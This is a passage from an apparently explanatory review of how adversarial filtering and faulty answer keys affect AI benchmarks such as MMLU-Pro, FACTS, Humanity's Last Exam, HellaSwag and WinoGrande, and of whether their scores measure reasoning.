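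Models from the same family as panel members also score lower, even if they did not vote themselves. Li compared panels of eight with four members from one model family against panels with only one member from it. Non-voting models from that family scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks the first kind of panel kept, relative to similar models from other families. The loss was detectable for six of the seven families, all except Mistral. It is small next to the 4-point loss from voting, and smaller than the gap between most models on a leaderboard. But a larger panel does not reliably remove it, because the part of the penalty that came from other members of the same family did not shrink as panels grew.

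### Whether panel filtering reverses rankings

A lower score for panel members matters most if it ranks them below models that are actually weaker. Li counted how many pairs of models swapped places between a full benchmark and its filtered subset, and compared this with the number of swaps in random subsets of the same size. Under a stricter definition, a swap is a *reversal* only if the score differences between the two models on the full benchmark and on the filtered subset are both statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs compared.

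| Filtered set | Pairs of models | Pairs that swapped | Swaps in random subsets | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard (148 of 1,140 tasks) | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro: filter models and unrelated systems | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| The same, counting only systems with at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | not reported |
| The same as the second row, plus descendants of the filter models | 11,781 | 909 | not reported | 36 |

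Filtering changed the ranking on BigCodeBench-Hard no more than random selection would. It changed the ranking on the MMLU questions far more, but mainly among systems that scored about as well as guessing, which gives 25% on four-option questions. The 31 unrelated systems that had scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24% and 27% on the kept questions. Among systems well above chance, defined by a 30% cut-off, the number of swaps was within the range for random subsets. This supports the second of the two readings that Phang and colleagues gave, though Li chose the cut-off after seeing the results.

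Li established no ranking reversals among the five filter models with archived results and the 70 systems unrelated to them. All 36 reversals appeared after Li added systems derived from the filter models. In each case, the system that lost its lead was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and four of the eight filter models belonged to the Llama-2 family. Filtering thus penalised the whole family, including fine-tuned versions that were not used as filters.

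Difficulty alone can reorder weak models, so Li also drew comparison subsets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct answer. Of 770 pairs made up of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 swapped order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. This difference cannot all be attributed to the panel, because people reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the panel voted, and the released data do not show which questions were removed at each stage. The matched subsets were also up to two points easier than the kept questions.

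It is similarly uncertain how much the panel members themselves lose on MMLU-Pro. On the kept MMLU questions, their average deficit was 1.68 points, larger than that of any of the 53,130 groups of five that Li could form from unrelated systems of similar accuracy. On MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, which have up to ten options, six filter models lost 1.57 points, but about one in seven comparable groups of unrelated systems lost at least as much.

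Li recommends that dataset builders publish the names and families of the panel models, the filtering rule, how it handles ties, and every model's answer to every question. A leaderboard should list panel models and other models from the same families separately, and state whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the panel's vote.

### Keeping the adversary out of the ranking

Some builders avoid the problem by filtering with models they do not rank. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four factuality tests from Google, including FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 short questions that models must answer from memory, such as what the boiling point of triphosgene is. Cheng and colleagues gave each candidate question to five strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, and kept only the questions that none of them answered correctly. The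 leaderboard ranks proprietary models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude, so none of the ranked models were used in the filtering.

Cheng and colleagues could filter the questions only with a provisional answer key, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to a search engine. Filtering with this key concentrates its errors in the surviving questions, because when Gemini's answer was wrong, an open-weight model that answered correctly did not match it, and the question looked hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore had three people verify every surviving question against the web and find a Wikipedia page that confirms the answer. The annotators could correct a faulty question or answer, and another person then approved the correction. Since the filter ran before the corrections, some of the five models may have already answered a corrected question correctly. That makes the test a little easier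 than intended, which is much less harmful than a wrong key.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is ranked on FACTS Parametric, but it also helped select the questions and grades the responses. The test includes only questions for which it had found an answer with a Wikipedia source. It came second with 63.2%, behind Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4%. Cheng and colleagues checked the grading against a panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 and got the same ranking, but it is unclear from the scores whether the choice of questions helped Gemini.

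Another of the four tests, FACTS Search, did use a ranked model as its adversary. It excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without a search tool, and it ranks models on their answers with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished last of 15 models, with 60.0%. Li found that voting in one setting can lower a model's score in another, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the smaller models ranked, so its position may have nothing to do with the filter.

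Some filtered tests may instead favour the models used to filter them. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests in Japanese whether language models refuse unethical medical requests. It includes only requests that at least two of five models had refused, which could raise the scores of models from the same families. To check for this, Liu, Li and colleagues compared 15 models from those families with three from outside them, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. The models from the filter families scored about one point higher on average on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

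Liu and colleagues add that only the Claude and GPT models scored well above the outside models, while Gemini and DeepSeek scored below them. A general advantage for families used in the filter would not produce this pattern. The evidence is still weak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with three outside models, a test can detect only a large difference. Average scores also depend on both the filter and how cautious each family already is. Scoring every model on the rejected requests too, and comparing how much each model's score rises on the kept ones, would separate the two effects.

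### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows what happens to labels when builders screen very hard questions against very strong models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from specialists around the world and released the test in January 2025. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. Scale AI reported in April 2025 that the set was final at 2,500 questions, after the builders removed errors the public found through a bug-bounty programme and questions that a web search could answer.

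Later that year, the research organisation FutureHouse used outside experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers to check the answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions that need no image. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports the same audit and adds that HLE's reviewers had only a few minutes per question and did not have to check fully whether the answer was right.

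Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that only questions the leading models failed could enter. By the calculation at the start of this section, if 5% of the submitted questions had wrong answers, that rule alone would raise the share to 30% only if the models had solved about 88% of the questions with correct answers. If 15% had wrong answers, the models would have needed to solve about 59%. The rule can therefore explain such an error rate only if the models solved most of the questions with correct answers or if many answers were wrong from the start, and a few minutes of review would not have caught many of the wrong answers.

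The makers published the benchmark in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that they update as people report faults.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, from Alibaba, of all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several leading models attempted it eight times, and internal experts then decided whether to accept it. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for flawed questions they could fix without changing what the questions test, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The experts could not establish whether the remaining 689 questions and their answers were sound.

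Not all of the 1,143 are wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scoring. Zhai and colleagues also tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and the table shows the scores of seven. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

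| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
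| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The two sets of gains give an estimate of how many questions had a flaw that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the test. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

Before the revision, every model in the table did much worse on the flawed questions than on the test as a whole. Afterwards, every model did better on them than on the whole test. Many of these questions had therefore seemed hard only because the answer key was wrong. One was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model plays both parts. In theory the share is exactly 1, but the official answer was less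 than 1 because different hardware routines round numbers differently. A model that reasoned correctly was therefore marked wrong, which helped the question get into the benchmark.

The audit may overstate the gains. The experts had a reason to look harder at questions where the leading models repeatedly contradicted the official answer, so they were more likely to find a wrong official answer when the models had answered correctly than when the models had made the same mistake. Some of the auditors work on Qwen, one of the models tested, but Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points is near the bottom of the range.

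The revision did not change the models' order on the full test, except to break a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. It did shrink the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Wrong answers in the key had lowered some models' scores more than others', and DeepSeek V3.2 gained most from the corrections.

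In September 2026 the makers released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. If 30% of a test's answers were wrong, a model could score at most about 70% unless it shared some of the key's mistakes, so the top score is evidence that HLE-Diamond's key is more accurate than the one FutureHouse checked.

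## Do scores on filtered benchmarks measure reasoning?

*Construct validity* is how well a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. For SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, that ability is commonsense reasoning. People conclude that a model with a low score lacks common sense and that a model with a high score has it, but either conclusion can be false when the other is true. If the wrong answers contain faults that only strong models detect, weak models will fail and strong ones will succeed, and neither result will depend on reasoning about the situation.

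The HellaSwag and WinoGrande papers make a good case for trusting the scores. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94.0% on WinoGrande, while the best models in the original papers scored 47.3% and 79.1%, respectively. Shallow methods did poorly. fastText scored 31.6% on HellaSwag, and RoBERTa scored at chance on WinoGrande when given only the words around the pronoun. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that without such filtering, nobody could tell whether a model had acquired common sense or had learned patterns that puzzle writers repeat without noticing.

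People may find a question easy because its wrong answers are nonsense, and a stronger model may detect patterns that a shallow classifier misses.

### An audit of HellaSwag's questions

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, first posted in 2025 and since revised, reports an audit of all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the problems in each question. The auditors told the model which ending was meant to be correct, so that its labels would not depend on whether it could solve the question. The table gives the percentage of questions in which it found each problem.

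| Problem | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language error in the context | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Language error in the correct ending | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Language error in at least one wrong ending | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| Implausible wrong ending | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| Illogical correct ending | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Another ending fits equally well | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
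| A wrong ending fits best | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

An ending counted as "implausible" if it was garbled or incoherent regardless of context. One such ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. One implausible ending out of three was enough to flag a question, so the flagged 85.1% may still include questions with plausible distractors. Ruling out only one ending leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

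To check Gemini's labels, two people labelled 100 of the questions. On language errors in the wrong endings, the two people agreed on 73% of the questions, and Gemini agreed with one of them on 72% and with the other on 69%. On implausible endings, the two people agreed on only 40%. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.24, which is worse than chance. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% and with the other on 47%.

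The published agreement figures imply that one person flagged about 60 more questions than the other. If Gemini flagged about 85 of the 100, matching its rate on the whole set, one person must have flagged a similar number and the other only about 25. The 85.1% figure therefore depends heavily on what a reader counts as incoherent. The 68.6% figure is more reliable, although agreement on that label was only moderate (alpha of 0.48).

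Faults in the context or the correct ending can make a question harder without requiring more reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 62% on the whole HellaSwag set, 52% where the correct ending contained a language error and 38% where that ending was incoherent. A low score might therefore partly reflect bad questions.

The faulty questions are too few to explain the low scores of 2019. If Gemini's labels are right, a perfect reasoner would lose about one point on questions where a wrong ending fits best and about four on those with two equally good endings, whereas BERT-Large was 48 points behind people. Language errors in the correct ending don't seem to lower strong models' scores either. Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing from a list of the four endings, scored 93% on questions with such errors and 92% overall.

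BERT's failure is weak evidence about common sense in general, because the distractors were chosen because they had fooled BERT. RoBERTa, a closely related model, reached 85.2% about two months after BERT's result.

### What happens when the context is removed

The auditors also gave ten models the endings without the context. They scored all ten by *likelihood*, which means calculating the probability of each ending's text and taking the most probable one. They also tested the two largest models by *generation*, in which the model sees all four endings and writes the number of its choice. The table's accuracy without context is the sum of two figures from the audit, one for questions answered correctly both with and without the context and one for those answered correctly only without it. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

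| Model and scoring method | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without | Same answer both times | Same and right | Same and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, likelihood | 62 | 47 | 69 | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B, likelihood | 59 | 44 | 70 | 40 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, likelihood | 66 | 48 | 69 | 45 | 24 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, likelihood | 69 | 52 | 71 | 49 | 23 |
| Granite 3.1 1B, likelihood | 62 | 47 | 72 | 44 | 28 |
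| Pythia 1B, likelihood | 45 | 37 | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PleIAs 1B, likelihood | 41 | 34 | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, likelihood | 42 | 32 | 65 | 26 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, likelihood | 84 | 62 | 71 | 60 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B, likelihood | 87 | 65 | 74 | 64 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92 | 70 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. When the auditors replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, the average was about 65%. They conclude that HellaSwag is a weak proxy for commonsense reasoning, because the context is not decisive in most questions.

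Unchanged answers are a poor measure of how much a model uses the context, because they include repeated mistakes. More than half of Pythia's unchanged answers were wrong both times. A model can also use the context and still choose the same ending it would have chosen without it. The loss of accuracy is more informative. Without the context, Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 92% to 70% in generation, keeping about two-thirds of its lead over guessing. OLMo 2 32B kept only about two-fifths. BERT kept about four-fifths of its lead on SWAG, but unlike these models, it had been trained on the endings alone.

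On about 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right ending without seeing the context, which would almost never happen by chance. At least one model chose the right ending on 75% of the questions, which is below the 94% expected if the ten had guessed independently, though the auditors present this figure too as a sign of weakness. On the remaining quarter, all ten chose a wrong ending. This fits how Zellers and colleagues built the dataset, by picking distractors that BERT scored higher than the real ending.

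Garbled distractors don't seem to account for most of a strong model's success either. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 93% in generation on questions with an implausible wrong ending and 92% on all questions. Since the former make up 85.1% of the set, its score on the rest was about 86%. Rounding in the published figures makes that estimate uncertain by about six points either way, and the labels are unreliable, but the model clearly did well without an obviously garbled option to discard.

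The auditors doubt that the models had simply memorised the questions. When the context was removed, models were no more likely to keep their answers on questions that closely resemble one in HellaSwag's training set than on other questions. This check is limited because a model's training data could have included the validation questions themselves.

### Why endings that fooled BERT look wrong to later models

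HellaSwag's filtering kept the endings that fooled BERT-Large, and the human review then kept those that people found least plausible, so the remaining distractors tend to fool BERT but seem absurd to people. A later model that is better at modeling ordinary writing will detect more of the faults that people notice, and the distractors will stop fooling it.

Trichelair and colleagues argued in 2018 that recognizing an absurd ending in SWAG sometimes takes common sense and sometimes only a sense of what sounds natural. In their terms, SWAG lacks *internal validity*, because its design does not rule out that a model scores well by telling human-written endings from machine-written ones.

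One study gives a SWAG example in which someone is lifting a piñata and the right ending is that it "falls on the ground". Readers can reject two of the wrong endings, "bounces bigger than a third" and "slumps across his shoulder back", without seeing the first sentence. But the study's BERT model scored 10.9 points higher with the context than without it, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had some understanding of the situations described.

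Tests on other benchmarks support their suspicion about the mixed sources. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight language models the answer options, without the questions, from HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, a test of school science. The models had no special training, only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. They beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. The highest score was LLaMA-2 70B's 58.5% on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks with human-written correct answers and model-written wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to produce all the options in the same way.

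*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the highest known score on HellaSwag without the question is about 70%. It adds that a model that can answer from the choices alone does not necessarily do so when it has the question.

### When success without the question is not a shortcut

A student may do well on a multiple-choice exam without reading the question, by knowing which statements are false. Language models can also do well without the question, and Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for how.

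- **Memory.** They gave the models the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four empty options, or with none. Only a model that remembered which letter was correct could do better than the baseline. The models barely did so, and only once.
- **Single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all the options together, so the models were also comparing options with one another. On HellaSwag the result varied. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when judging endings one at a time. For LLaMA, seeing the other endings helped more than seeing the context.
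- **Guessing the question.** They had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as giving it the options directly. In a sample from ARC, LLaMA had written an answerable question and chosen the official answer in 43 cases, and in 42% of these its question had the same meaning as the real one.

Reconstructing a missing question from its answer choices takes some reasoning, but Balepur and colleagues find that this explains only part of models' success without the question. They attribute the rest to surface cues or to strategies they did not test. They examined the guessed questions only on ARC, because HellaSwag's long contexts made the guesses hard to interpret.

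Newer models write out their reasoning, which makes their strategies easier to see. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA, but not HellaSwag. Given only the answer options, without the question, all 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised their options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

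One researcher then sorted 180 of the written explanations for ARC by strategy. Some relied on trivial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, identified how the options were related or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% if it answered wrongly. Trivial cues were more common in explanations for wrong answers.

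The written explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks, including whether the explanations mentioned cues the researchers had planted, and they treat the results as tentative evidence. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

These studies change how an answer-only score should count against a benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, considers how models answer correctly without seeing the question. Models did slightly worse on questions that it classed as having shortcuts, but much better on questions that models could answer from the options alone. Deleting every question that models can answer this way would remove many that they find easy because they know the subject.

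PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, shows how hard it is to separate reasoning from other influences on a score. The HellaSwag auditors turned their checks into a software package, BenCheck, and used it to test the model Gemma 3 12B on several benchmarks. These included the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected, multilingual version of PIQA.

| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Question removed | Question replaced by filler |
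|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 70.0 |

Without the question, Gemma kept about three-quarters of its lead over guessing on PIQA. It was not relying on the six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues used on TruthfulQA, because those features cannot separate PIQA's right and wrong answers (AUC 0.509). Gemma may have detected that one option would not work for any purpose, used a subtler cue or memorised the questions.

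Filler text also lowered Gemma's HellaSwag score to 12 points below its score with no context. A model that ignored the text before the endings would have scored the same in both cases, so the context does influence Gemma's choices, even if many questions can be answered without it.

### WinoGrande after filtering

WinoGrande is the only benchmark in the table on which Gemma fell to chance without the question. Its options are usually single words such as "trophy" and "suitcase", which give a model almost nothing to judge, so the result is less impressive than it would be with longer options.

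Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a harder check in *Back to Square One*. They trained RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on sentences with information removed. One version left out the two candidates, as in "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Neither version contains enough information to solve the question, so a score above 50% suggests that the model is using some other cue to the answer. They also counted how often the model got both sentences of a twin pair right, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The second row below contains only the Winograd questions that word associations don't solve.

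| Test set | Full sentences | Both twins right | Candidates removed | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7 | 79.4 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| The same, without associative questions | 89.5 | 79.1 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| WinoGrande (development set) | 71.5 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

The expert-written Winograd puzzles contained more cues than WinoGrande's crowdsourced, filtered ones. This is evidence that WinoGrande's human checks and AFLite together removed much of what a model could exploit. The evidence also comes from a different test than the one Sakaguchi and colleagues used to check their filtering, which relied on RoBERTa representations.

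The pair scores show a different weakness. On the Winograd puzzles, the two percentages correspond to 28 failed pairs out of 136, with exactly one mistake in each. In every failed pair, RoBERTa must therefore have chosen the same object for both sentences even though one changed word reverses the answer, as if the trophy were the answer whether "it" is too large or too small. The same calculation doesn't work for WinoGrande, because AFLite left about a third of its questions without a twin.

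Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before any training on such puzzles. They replaced the pronoun with the correct object, hid the deciding word, as in "because the trophy is too ...", and compared the probabilities the models gave to "large" and "small". Under the stricter pair scoring, all the models performed at chance. Training on more WinoGrande questions helped, but each small gain took a very large number of them. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned much of their apparent common sense from the training questions, and they recommend using WinoGrande for evaluation but not for training.

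Their conclusion goes further than their data support. The models could not have learned most facts about trophies and suitcases from 40,000 unrelated sentences, so the training may have taught them to use knowledge they already had but did not show when filling in blanks. The transfer result also suggests this. RoBERTa, trained only on WinoGrande, scored 89.7% on the Winograd puzzles and 89.5% on the non-associative ones. By contrast, BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag. Training on WinoGrande taught RoBERTa something that carried over to another dataset, though the two share a format.

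A low score on WinoGrande is also hard to interpret. Gemma 3 12B, a far newer and larger model than RoBERTa, got 58.9% on the development set, where RoBERTa got 71.5%. Few people would conclude from this that Gemma has less common sense than RoBERTa. Gemma had no training on the task, and the way BenCheck presents and scores the questions may not suit it.

*WinoWhat* (2025) casts doubt on high WinoGrande scores. Every model tested did worse on paraphrased versions of the validation sentences than on the originals, in every category of common sense, and memorisation of the originals does not fully explain the drop. Even if a score is valid, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) cautions that working out what a pronoun refers to may draw on only a limited part of the common sense needed to understand language.

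### Changing the questions

Paraphrases test whether a model depends on the wording, but not whether it can use the same knowledge for another purpose. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains seven variants of each of 1,600 questions from HellaSwag and a new Chinese counterpart, or 11,200 new questions in all. A language model wrote the variants and people checked them. In one variant, the model being tested has to infer the context from the ending. In another, it has to put the sentences in order, and in a third, none of the usual endings fits and it has to reject them all.

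Li and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 and earlier. On the English questions, people scored 95.6% on the originals and 96.0% on the variants, so the changes did not make the questions harder for people. GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 70.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 85.1% to 66.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 72.0% to 47.8%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not truly understand the knowledge behind the questions.

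How much scores fell depended on the variant. Rewording the context and the correct ending lowered scores only slightly, which suggests that the models had not just memorised HellaSwag's phrasing. But this variant keeps the original wrong endings, so a model that recognises those endings by their faults would also score well on it.

Negation was by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9.0%. In one original question, a woman grabs a barbell, and the correct ending is that she lifts it over her head. In the negated version, the model must choose what she "will not" do, and the correct answer is that she "swings and lands in her arms". A score this far below chance means the models kept choosing the likely action, as though "not" were absent.

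The scoring method encourages this, though it could also be a failure of reasoning. In their basic test, Li and colleagues scored the open-weight models by likelihood, and a sentence about a woman not swinging into her own arms is improbable as text even though it is true. When the models instead wrote out their reasoning in English after three worked examples, their average accuracy on all the variants rose from 44.8% to 65.5%. Without the worked examples, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy to 37.6%. At least 20 points of the models' apparent lack of common sense therefore came from the way they were tested.

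The variants also inherit some of HellaSwag's faults. One variant changes the story so that a formerly wrong ending becomes right. The woman decides not to lift the barbell and, "instead of lifting", she swings and lands in her arms. People can still choose this ending by ruling out the alternatives, but no one would expect it to happen next.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

Removing or rewriting parts of a question tests one benchmark at a time. Psychologists also check a test by comparing it with others. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in a similar order (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should agree less (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It grouped HellaSwag under reasoning, with tests of mathematics, legal argument and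 matching database records, and put MMLU under knowledge.

One study excluded four benchmarks on which models' scores were too close together and four whose scores depended mainly on the format of the answers, but it kept HellaSwag. Among the remaining tests of ability, pairs of reasoning benchmarks ranked models about as similarly as pairs made up of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

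The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared two statistical models that predict which questions each AI model gets right. One gives each AI model a single ability score for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate score for each. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, separate scores should predict held-out answers better. Separate scores improved AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, so they helped no more when the benchmarks tested different concepts than when both tested reasoning.

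Across the reasoning, reading-comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or open answers graded by a language model, predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. The regression coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. Part of the agreement between two multiple-choice tests may therefore come from their shared format.

This approach avoids some problems of the other tests. A model may know the answer without the context, or a variant may be badly written, but neither would produce a consistent pattern across dozens of benchmarks. But the approach cannot detect a cue that stronger models use better. If good models are better at spotting machine-written endings, HellaSwag will rank them correctly for the wrong reason. The auditors of HellaSwag similarly concede that its scores may still be a useful engineering signal.

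Desai and colleagues also devised a test of whether a benchmark fits another concept better than its own. They applied it to three benchmarks, not including HellaSwag, and found, for example, that one measure of social bias ranks models more like a reasoning test does. They did not control for general ability, so two benchmarks may rank models alike only because better models do better on nearly everything.
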